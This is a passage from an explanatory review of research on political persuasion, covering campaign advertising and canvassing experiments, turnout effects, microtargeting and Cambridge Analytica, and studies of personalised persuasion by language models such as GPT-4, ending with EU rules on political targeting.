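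Four of these experiments measured effects in the last two months of the 2016 campaign and found an average of about −0.25 points (interval −2.2 to 1.7). Adding them to the earlier studies of personal contact gives an average of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). Incompetence is unlikely to explain these small effects, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary in 2015 and raised turnout in North Carolina by about two points in 2016, more than most doorstep campaigns achieve.

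Kalla and Broockman think the main obstacle is the party label, which tells most voters in a general election which candidate they will prefer. By the final weeks, voters have also already heard the arguments they are likely to remember. If this is right, persuasion should work better in votes without party labels. On ballot measures, where people vote on a policy, the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, it was 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the evidence there is weaker.

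Kalla and Broockman found two circumstances in which campaigns seemed to persuade people in general elections. One was when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign spent heavily on finding the voters who would mind. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not know that their Republican senator often disagreed with them. The letters moved the vote against him by 3.9 points. Few campaigns could copy this because most voters do not answer such surveys, though Working America later used early experiments to choose which voters to visit. Kalla and Broockman also warn that the few positive results could be flukes.

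### Effects that fade

The other circumstance was early contact, measured straight away. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers randomise when and how heavily it advertised in different media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment, which tracked opinion by telephone while the campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks with advertisements, but the effect a week later was −0.17 points.

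J-PAL calculates that a 5-point shift among Texas's 14 million voters would amount to 700,000 people, at a cost of less than $5 each. But their support would last only about a week, and the election was months away.

Kalla and Broockman found three other campaigns in which researchers had measured the effect of early contact more than once. The table below gives the effects in percentage points. Kalla and Broockman's figure for the Texas advertisements differs slightly from J-PAL's.

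| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All four effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none of the others are. The later estimates are imprecise, with standard errors between 1.4 and 3.4 points, so any one of them could have missed a modest effect. The pattern repeated across rows is more convincing than any single row. An experiment in the spring that surveys people straight after the message is therefore weak evidence about votes in November.

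### Advertisements tested in surveys

In most tests of political advertisements, people watch a video and answer questions immediately. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) report 59 such experiments, with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Every week for 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed a new sample of Americans either one or two current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance.

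On average, an advertisement shifted ratings of its target candidate by a statistically significant 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, but the standard error was just as large, so the true effect could have been zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

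Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results on ratings, readers would have seen one large success and three advertisements that backfired. Theorists might then have invented reasons for the difference. With 59 results side by side, the variation looks much like chance.

The effect on votes is clearer in larger samples. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments, covering 617 advertisements and about half a million people. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns commissioned the experiments from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The researchers had the company's complete archive of such tests, so no one could have left out the disappointing ones. Viewers rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate, and the table gives the results in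 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the standard deviation of the true effects, after removing variation due to chance.

| Elections | Average effect of one advertisement | Spread between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly for Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The averages for 2020 are more reliable than the one for 2018, because in 2018 people in the comparison group were more likely to skip questions or answer "no opinion". Researchers now compare the persuasive power of conversational AI with results like these, so it matters how far the results apply to real elections.

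### From the survey to the ballot box

These studies and Kalla and Broockman's finding of zero can both be right, because they measured different things. The survey participants had agreed to watch, saw the whole advertisement, and answered within minutes. Voters at home may be out of the room when the advertisement airs, hear the other side's reply the same evening, and vote weeks later. A person can also tell a survey that she is slightly more likely to support a candidate without coming close to changing her vote.

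Election results give some idea of how much the effect shrinks. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. One of its two main methods compares neighbouring counties on either side of a border between media markets, much as Shapiro and colleagues did to check their results for supermarket brands. By this method, 100 more airings than the opponent in the last two months of a presidential campaign raised a candidate's share of the two-party vote by 0.018 percentage points. The other method, which used all counties, gave 0.027. A simple comparison that adjusted only for the year gave 0.158, perhaps because campaigns advertise more where they already expect to do well.

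They estimate that in 2012, the average person in the area saw the advertisement three or four times for every 100 airings. Each viewing therefore added about 0.005 to 0.009 points on election day. Hewitt and colleagues found an effect of 0.8 points in their surveys, roughly 100 to 200 times as large. The comparison is crude, since one figure comes from a rating scale and the other from votes, but differences in wording can hardly explain a gap this large.

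It also removes most of the conflict with Kalla and Broockman. An effect of 0.02 points lies well inside their interval of −0.29 to 0.55, and none of their 49 experiments was large enough to detect it. "Zero" fairly describes the effect of one contact on the average voter, but a rich campaign can still win votes by buying millions of contacts.

Television advertising is an expensive way to gain votes. Sides and colleagues estimate that each extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. At the Senate price, spending $2 million more than an opponent would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed several recent results.

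Advertisements do more for less familiar candidates. In the comparison of neighbouring counties, an advantage of 100 airings added 0.04 points in Senate races, 0.19 in races for state attorney general and 0.35 in races for state treasurer, the last being about 19 times the presidential figure. Few people have a firm opinion about a candidate for state treasurer. Similarly, eBay's search advertisements worked on new users but had no detectable effect on regular ones.

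Sides and colleagues conclude that television advertising works mainly by persuading voters rather than by raising turnout. They found that advertisements in one race had little effect on the others. If Democratic advertisements worked mainly by bringing more Democrats to the polls, they would help every Democrat on the ballot.

### What a campaign gains by testing first

When some advertisements work better than others, a campaign can gain by finding its best one before paying to show it. Judgement is a poor guide to which one that will be. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants rate the advertisements on features that academics and consultants consider important, such as tone, speaker, emotion and new facts. Only one of 39 comparisons gave statistically clear results in the same direction every time. "Pushier" advertisements did more for candidates' favourability in both sets of 2020 elections,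 though not for voting intentions.

Experiments are better at identifying the most effective advertisements. The standard deviation of advertisements' effects is about half the average effect. If a campaign makes five advertisements, the best will be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A campaign that could identify it with certainty would gain nearly 60 per cent more votes from the same airtime than it would by running an average advertisement.

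Real tests are less certain and cost money. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make each advertisement, $2.50 for each person in a test, and $200 in airtime for each vote. The campaign did best when it spent 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing. Testing raised the gain from 5,000 votes to about 6,600 with a total budget of $1 million, and from 25,000 to about 40,000 with $5 million. Testing therefore increases the advantage of the richer campaign, which can afford larger tests and then show the advertisement that tested best to more people.

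Small tests may achieve much less. The presidential tests in the archive had about 700 people per advertisement. Suppose answers still have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjusting for party and other characteristics. The standard error for each advertisement is then about 0.9 points, three times the true spread of 0.3. The apparent winner will therefore often be no better than the rest. A campaign with $500,000 for testing could make ten advertisements and show each to 14,000 people, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points.

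The simulations also assume that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the election. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this, and the effect of an advertisement that does best in the first few minutes could also fade fastest. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable.

### Getting supporters to vote

Campaigns have a better record of raising turnout than of persuading voters. *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2016) cites pooled results from more than 200 experiments, in which doorstep canvassing raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point on average, mail by 0.7 and phone calls by 0.4. These averages include people who never answered the door or the phone. Facebook tried to raise turnout on a far larger scale in 2010, with a message to 61 million users.

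Almost all of these experiments tested a single contact, while a presidential campaign may contact the same person dozens of times. Enos and Fowler estimated the combined effect of such contacts in 2012 by comparing people in the same media market but different states. Residents of the Denver market saw the same television whether they lived in Colorado, where both parties campaigned hard, or in Wyoming, which both ignored. The comparison suggests that the campaigns raised turnout by 7 to 8 percentage points in the most heavily targeted states and brought out 2.6 million additional voters.

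A rough calculation shows this is plausible. In Nevada, Republican Mitt Romney's campaign attempted about five phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and 0.5 visits per eligible voter. If each attempt had the average effect found in the experiments, the total effect would be about 3 points, and an equal effort by Barack Obama's campaign would double it to 6.

This was not a randomised experiment, and people in a closely fought state may be keener to vote because their votes are more likely to matter. Enos and Fowler reply that before 2008, voters in such states had the same incentive but the parties contacted far fewer of them, and turnout differed little from that in other states.

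Both parties were mobilising their own supporters, so the effect on the result was much smaller than the effect on turnout. A single organisation can still gain more votes from mobilisation than from persuasion. Kalla and Broockman estimate that Working America's canvassers gained more net votes by getting supporters to the polls than they would have by trying to convert people.

### Digital campaigns in 2016 and 2020

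In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested an $8.9 million social media advertising programme against Donald Trump in the 2020 presidential election. For eight months, the programme showed selected people in five closely fought states advertisements meant to persuade them to vote for Joe Biden. The researchers used public records, so they could see whether people voted but not for whom.

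Average turnout did not detectably change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between these two changes was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). If it is real, two small shifts that both helped the sponsor roughly cancelled out in the average.

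Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured effects on votes directly by randomly choosing the precincts where digital advertisements would run. The advertisements appeared more than 1.1 million times. Their estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. The samples included about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, views of the candidates, donations or turnout. Most of the presidential advertisements went to the advertising party's own supporters, and appeals for money were the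 most common kind.

Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian propaganda on Twitter before the 2016 American election and changes in attitudes or voting. The propaganda came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts. They combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on the accounts each person followed. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. Posts from American politicians and news organisations far outnumbered the Russian ones.

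This study had no random assignment, and its sample was too small to detect an effect of a fraction of a point. It also leaves out Russia's other activities, such as the release of hacked emails. But a large effect through Twitter is unlikely, because the posts mostly reached people who already supported the candidate the posts favoured.

### Whether rival campaigns cancel each other out

Randomised experiments can rule out the possibility that these effects are small only because powerful campaigns are evenly matched, which the Erie County study of 1940 could not do. The opponent doesn't know who is in the treatment group, so it cannot aim a reply at those people alone. Its messages reach both groups equally, and the difference between the groups measures what the extra contact added. As Kalla and Broockman argue, their average of zero therefore cannot come from two large effects cancelling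 out.

Voters may also be saturated by the end of a campaign. The hundredth leaflet may do nothing even if the first few mattered, and experiments in the last weeks measure the effect of something like the hundredth. But Kalla and Broockman point out that most of the voters in their 2016 experiments had received no other persuasive visit, and that contact did change votes in hard-fought contests over ballot measures. Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements worked about as well in closely fought states, where people had already seen far more of them, as elsewhere. These findings do not show what would happen if a whole campaign disappeared.

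Opposing campaigns' advertisements largely cancel each other out in election results. In the average county with a Senate race, Sides and colleagues counted about 1,760 Democratic airings and 1,640 Republican ones in the last two months. By their estimates, the Democrats' lead in airings was worth less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the Republicans had stopped advertising while the Democrats continued, the same estimates imply that the Republicans would have lost 0.6 to 0.9 points, assuming that each airing counts equally. Each side therefore has a reason to keep advertising, even though the two sides' combined advertising barely changes the result.

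The objection applies more strongly to the Facebook and Instagram experiment, because it removed both parties' advertisements at once. Pro-Biden and pro-Trump effects could have offset each other in the average. But the researchers also found no effect when they looked at Democrats and Republicans separately, and offsetting effects would not explain why people knew no less about politics without the advertisements.

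Competition probably reduces the effect of campaigns in a different way, by exposing most voters to both sides before any particular message reaches them. The larger effects of early advertising fit this explanation. If it is right, we can infer little from American general elections about places where one party controls the news.

### Deep canvassing

The results of deep canvassing are harder to reconcile with these findings. A deep canvasser has a longer conversation with a voter, asks about the voter's experiences, listens without judging and shares a personal story. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested the technique in Miami, where 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, some about prejudice against transgender people and others about recycling.

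The conversations on prejudice lasted about ten minutes. Three months later, the people who had taken part still felt warmer towards transgender people than the comparison group did. The difference was larger than the average change in Americans' feelings towards gay people between 1998 and 2012. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and remained higher after participants saw a video arguing the other side. *Science* had retracted an earlier study of the technique in 2015, after Broockman and Kalla, who ran this experiment, and a colleague found irregularities in its data.

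The contrast with campaign visits is partly due to the subject. Many people had thought little about transgender rights and had no party label to follow, so the issue was more like a ballot measure than a presidential race. The researchers measured attitudes rather than votes for a candidate, so the experiment does not contradict the near-zero average effect they found on candidate choice. It does show that the effects of a single conversation can last more than a week.

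The type of conversation also mattered. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reported three further experiments, with 230 canvassers and nearly 7,000 voters. Conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes towards groups such as unauthorised immigrants. When the canvasser and the voter also exchanged stories without judgement, attitudes changed for at least four months. The effect was about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 53rd percentile. Even this modest change required a trained canvasser for every conversation, so the technique is slow and expensive to use on millions of people.

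## Targeting messages to individuals

The results so far are mostly average effects of showing everyone the same message. Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose which message they see. A campaign might send a young renter an advertisement about housing and her grandfather one about pensions. Microtargeting works better than sending everyone the same message only if different messages persuade different people and the campaign can predict which message will persuade whom.

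### What targeting can add

The value of targeting is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message:

*V* = E[max τ<sub>*m*</sub>] − max E[τ<sub>*m*</sub>]

τ<sub>*m*</sub> is the effect of message *m* on one person, E is the average over everyone, and max is the largest value among the available messages. The table gives an example with two equally sized groups. Effects are in points.

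| What the sender does | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends message A to everyone | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends message B to everyone | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Sends each group its best message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Guesses each person's group, and is right 70% of the time | 2.55 | 1.7 | 2.125 |

Message A is the best single message to send to everyone, and perfect targeting would improve on it by half a point on average. A sender who guesses each person's group correctly 70 per cent of the time gets only a quarter of that gain. Below 60 per cent, targeting does worse than sending A to everyone, because each wrong guess in group 1 loses 1.5 points and each correct guess in group 2 gains only one.

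Targeting can be worthless even when people respond very differently to the same message. If message B moved group 2 by half a point instead of two points, A would be the best message for everyone and *V* would be zero, even though A moves group 1 three times as much as group 2. A campaign could use that difference to decide whom to contact, but it would send them all the same message.

Coppock found that most groups respond to political information in the same direction and by similar amounts, which leaves little room for targeting. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, contrasts such research with the claim that microtargeted campaigns can swing elections. The research and the claim could both be right if the important differences between people lay in something that most experiments had not measured, such as personality.

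### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy owned by the British group SCL, claimed to exploit such differences. It became notorious in 2018, when the public learned how it had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and set out its final conclusions in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

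The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, who had built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on users' friends unless the friends had blocked it, so the app may have gathered information on up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz scores and the pages people had "liked" to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz. His company sold SCL data covering about 30 million American voters. SCL matched these people by name, date of birth and location to the voter and consumer records it already held, scored them on traits such as partisanship, and looked for clusters of similar people to target with advertisements.

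The ICO found little special about these methods. SCL relied mainly on free, widely used software and bought most of its other data from commercial suppliers. In its marketing material, it claimed to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which appears to have been an exaggeration. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data SCL had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried about its leaders' public statements.

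Investigators suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish whether any particular part of a campaign had relied on what Kogan collected. Accounts also differ on Cambridge Analytica's role in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) write in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that the firm was involved in the Vote Leave campaign. The ICO found that it took no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party, and that Kogan's data could not have been used because it covered American voters. The confusion may come from AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had built software for SCL and also placed advertisements for Vote Leave.

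The regulator was investigating the use of personal data, so its findings don't show that the advertisements failed. But no randomised trial of them is known, and the people selling the service made the claims of great success. The breach of privacy was serious whether or not the advertisements worked. Facebook paid a penalty of £500,000, and Alexander Nix, an SCL director, was barred from running a company for seven years.

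### The limits of predicting individuals

Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested whether more data and better methods could make predictions more reliable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams received almost 13,000 facts about each of about 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine. The teams competed to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers then checked the predictions against data that the teams had not seen.

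They scored each entry by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average. Complex machine learning did little better than a standard regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

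Targeting a message requires predicting how a person will respond to it, which is different from predicting what that person will do. Predicting what someone will click on this afternoon is easier than predicting a teenager's life six years ahead, and a large platform has data on far more people. Facebook's advertising trials showed that it is good at finding likely buyers, but those people may be no more responsive to an advertisement than anyone else. A company can use its sales records to check predictions of who will buy, but not to find out which message would have worked best on each customer.

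### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence that matching messages to personality works. In three experiments, the researchers showed Facebook advertisements to about 3.7 million people. Facebook does not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their "likes" instead. In an older database of people who had taken a personality questionnaire, for example, liking the science-fiction series *Stargate* was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

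The first experiment advertised a beauty shop to women, with some advertisements written for introverts and others for extraverts. The second advertised a crossword app to people who scored high or low on openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. The table gives purchases or app installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Audience | Shown the matching advertisement | Shown the other advertisement |
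|---|---|---|
| Beauty shop: introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty shop: extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app: low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app: high openness | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matching beauty advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one, which amounted to about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching raised installations of the crossword app by 31 per cent.

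These comparisons set matching advertisements against mismatched ones, but an advertiser who does not target would normally send everyone the best single advertisement. For the beauty shop, that was the one written for introverts. With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, it would have brought in 13.6 purchases per 100,000 women, against 15.1 with matching, which reduces the advantage of matching from 54 to 11 per cent. Even that gain depends on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts, which could easily be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement written for people low in openness did at least as well as the other one in both groups, so showing it to everyone would have worked as well as matching.

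In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote an advertisement for a puzzle game whose likely players were mostly introverted. They replaced the company's standard promise of intense action with an offer to help players wind down after a hard day, which raised installations by about 15 per cent. The experiment had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the new text may have worked partly because it was a better advertisement regardless of personality, although Matz and colleagues report evidence that this does not explain the whole difference.

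Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in 2018. Facebook did not randomly decide who saw which advertisement. Within each audience, its system aimed each advertisement at the people most likely to respond, and these may have been different kinds of people for different advertisements. The matching advertisements might therefore have reached people who were already more likely to buy. In the crossword experiment, the four combinations each reached between about 9,000 and 29,000 people, so delivery was clearly uneven.

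Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's system was extremely unlikely to have produced the same pattern in several studies with different methods. They encouraged others to repeat the work with Facebook's newer A/B testing tools. Researchers have since questioned those tools too, because the delivery system still chooses who within each random group sees the advertisement, and its choices may differ between groups. When researchers aimed political advertisements at people of varied views, the system also selected among them, showing the advertisements mainly to those it predicted would agree.

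A further critique, by Sharp and colleagues, counted only clicks and found that matching had helped in two of five comparisons, about what chance would produce. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) rejected this conclusion in *Reply to Sharp et al*. Counting successes is a crude test because it ignores how large the differences were. But the critique does draw attention to an odd result in the beauty experiment, where matching raised purchases but not clicks. The matching advertisements may have attracted more serious customers, or Facebook may have shown them to people who were already more likely to buy.

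The experiments therefore give some evidence that a badly matched advertisement does worse, but little evidence that matching advertisements to personality works better than showing everyone the same good advertisement.

### Targeting by one attribute or several

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared targeting with the best single message. They chose messages using experimental results rather than guessing which argument suited which person. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 Americans each saw either one of many video advertisements or basic information about the policy in question. The policies were a bill on immigration and citizenship, and universal basic income. A machine-learning model then used the participants' answers to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person.

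The researchers then tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 new people. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and others saw the one the model had chosen for them using between one and four personal characteristics. Targeting was up to 70 per cent more effective than the best single advertisement. Once the model used one characteristic, such as party affiliation, adding others, such as age and moral values, gave no further benefit.

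This is evidence that targeting helps but that microtargeting adds little to it. If one attribute captures all the usable differences between voters, a campaign does not need a secret profile of each one. American campaigns can get party affiliation from public records in many states, or guess it from an address. The benefit of targeting varied considerably between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

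A 70 per cent gain can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single advertisement moves people by one point in a survey, targeting adds 0.7 points, and most of that may disappear before an election. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that campaigns that don't use targeting may be wasting persuasive power, but that "it's clearly not mind control".

Rand also pointed out that targeting is harder for political campaigns than for shops. A platform that sells products can see who bought them and keep adjusting what it shows people, but a campaign rarely gets such feedback. To build a targeting model, it has to pay for surveys like the one with 23,000 people, and it may need a new one for each issue.

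### Choosing whom to contact

Campaigns also use data to decide whom to contact. This can help even when a campaign has only one message, as long as it can find the people who respond to it most. Working America, whose canvassers took part in Kalla and Broockman's experiments, used an experiment to look for them. It canvassed a random selection of voters early in a campaign, looked for the kinds of people whose views had changed, and used the results to choose whom to visit later.

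The approach is sound in principle because it targets people who respond to a visit, while ordinary models target people who seem undecided. But it needs a lot of data. The four late experiments that Kalla and Broockman ran in 2016 measured an average effect to within about two points either way. If the same sample were split in half, the responses of the two halves would have to differ by about four points to be distinguishable from chance, and few visits have an effect that large.

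A campaign that checks many groups will also, by chance, find some that seem persuadable. Even if a visit has no effect on anyone, testing 20 separate groups will produce an average of one statistically significant result at the 5% level. The campaign can guard against this by testing the chosen group again in a new experiment, but that costs more money and takes time it may not have.

### Messages personalised by language models

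A language model can write a different advertisement for every voter at almost no cost, which is more versions than human writers could produce. Several teams therefore tested whether tailoring advertisements to individuals makes them more persuasive.

The first results, in 2024, were mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's personalities, political views or moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, the personalised messages were significantly more influential than those that weren't personalised. Simchon and colleagues found that people rated political advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive, and showed that a language model could produce and check such advertisements automatically. They warned that the two steps together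 could form a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit from tailoring in a larger experiment with a more demanding comparison. They asked 8,587 people for details such as age, education and party, and used GPT-4 to write messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some people got a message tailored to their own details. Others got one tailored to the wrong details, or the most persuasive message GPT-4 could write without any details. The table gives the change in support relative to a control group, in percentage points.

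| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to wrong details | Not tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| All four issues | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.226). That *p*-value implies a 95 per cent interval for the effect of tailoring from about −3.6 to 0.8 points, which makes a large benefit unlikely. Giving GPT-4 nine details about a person worked no better than giving it one.

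In the NATO results, correctly tailored messages did almost six times as well as wrongly tailored ones, but the untailored message (last column) did better than both. Without the untailored message for comparison, researchers could have reported the experiment as a large success for microtargeting.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from tailoring messages. In two experiments with about 1,800 people each, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about the role of teachers' political views in schools. People read a general message, read one written for them, or had one of two kinds of six-turn conversation with GPT-4. All four approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers had expected tailored messages to beat general ones, and conversations to beat both.

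Their experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more. If a general message moves people by 2.5 points, a 70 per cent gain, like the one Tappin and colleagues found, would add only 1.75 points. So the result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that a campaign would still pay for.

### Personalisation in conversation

A debate gives a model more chances to use information about someone. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a political or social question online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent, human or AI, was given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

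When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people ended up in greater agreement with its side were 81 per cent higher than for a human opponent without them (95 per cent interval 26 to 161). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40 per cent of people ended up agreeing after a debate with a human, an 81 per cent increase in the odds would raise this to about 55 per cent. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. Human debaters gained no clear benefit from the details.

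The 81 per cent figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without personalisation. It therefore does not prove that personalisation makes AI much more persuasive, though readers often take it that way. Nor does finding a significant result with the personal details and a non-significant one without them establish that the details made the difference, because the second result may have fallen only a little short of significance.

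*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models, some of which had information about the person. The researchers either just gave the model this information or also trained it to use the information. Changes in how developers trained and instructed the models made a much larger difference than personalisation, which added less than one percentage point to persuasion on average. That figure is the best available estimate of what personal data adds to a political conversation with AI. The earlier experiments could not have detected a benefit that small, so their failure to find one is consistent with this result.

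### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. A personalised message looks strong compared with one written for the wrong person, and a personalised AI looks strong compared with an ordinary human debater. Personalisation looks much weaker when the alternative is a good general message from the same model, which is the comparison that *V* requires.

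The studies also measured different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, and Matz and colleagues relied largely on people's own judgements of the messages, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured views on the issue itself. People may like a message that seems written for someone like them without changing their minds. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, people who got a correctly tailored message were 4 percentage points more likely to think it would appeal to someone somewhat similar to them, but it did not persuade them more.

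The method of choosing messages may explain why Tappin and colleagues found a benefit where Hackenburg and Margetts did not. Tappin and colleagues used a model trained on thousands of people's responses, while Hackenburg and Margetts relied on GPT-4's guesses about what would convince, say, a religious woman of 50 with a degree. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may represent such groups' beliefs inaccurately, or may reduce everyone in them to the most common view and produce stereotyped messages. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the best argument on these issues is the same for nearly everyone.

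Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence, then compared the summaries. The tailored and general messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. Targeting can add little if a model makes the same case to everyone in slightly different words.

Conversation narrows the difference further, because people reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk. A model given no information about a person in advance can still answer an objection they have just raised. The small effect in the *Science* experiments therefore measures the value of extra information beyond what the person says, not the value of adapting to people in general.

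All of these experiments gave the models fairly crude information about the people they addressed. An assistant that has talked with someone for months might know which arguments she has accepted before. None of the experiments tested the effect of such knowledge, which is closer to the experimental data that helped Tappin and colleagues. Hackenburg and Margetts regard their result as a lower limit on what models could achieve with personal data.

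### European limits on political targeting

In the European Union, rules that have applied in full since 10 October 2025 restrict how political advertisers may use such data online. An advertiser may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data directly from them and they gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. It may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, or target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU instead of adapting their systems.

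The ban on profiling by political opinion covers party affiliation. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment, a single attribute of this kind was enough for effective targeting, so the ban removes one of the more useful forms of targeting as well as the most intrusive ones.

The rules also require political advertisements to carry a label and explain any targeting. Such disclosure may protect people less than a ban. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a pop-up warning that appeared when a political message closely matched a person's personality. People still found the matching advertisements more persuasive.

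In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, GPT-4 needed no personal data to write a message that was persuasive to almost everyone. Limits on data and warnings about targeting do not affect such a message.

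## Nudging populations and manipulating individuals

Advertisements and campaign messages try to change what people think, but it is often easier to change the setting in which they choose. Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, call this setting the choice architecture, which includes the order of options on a form and what happens to people who do nothing. In *Nudge* (2008), they argued that governments and employers should change the choice architecture to nudge people towards better choices.

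### Why defaults work

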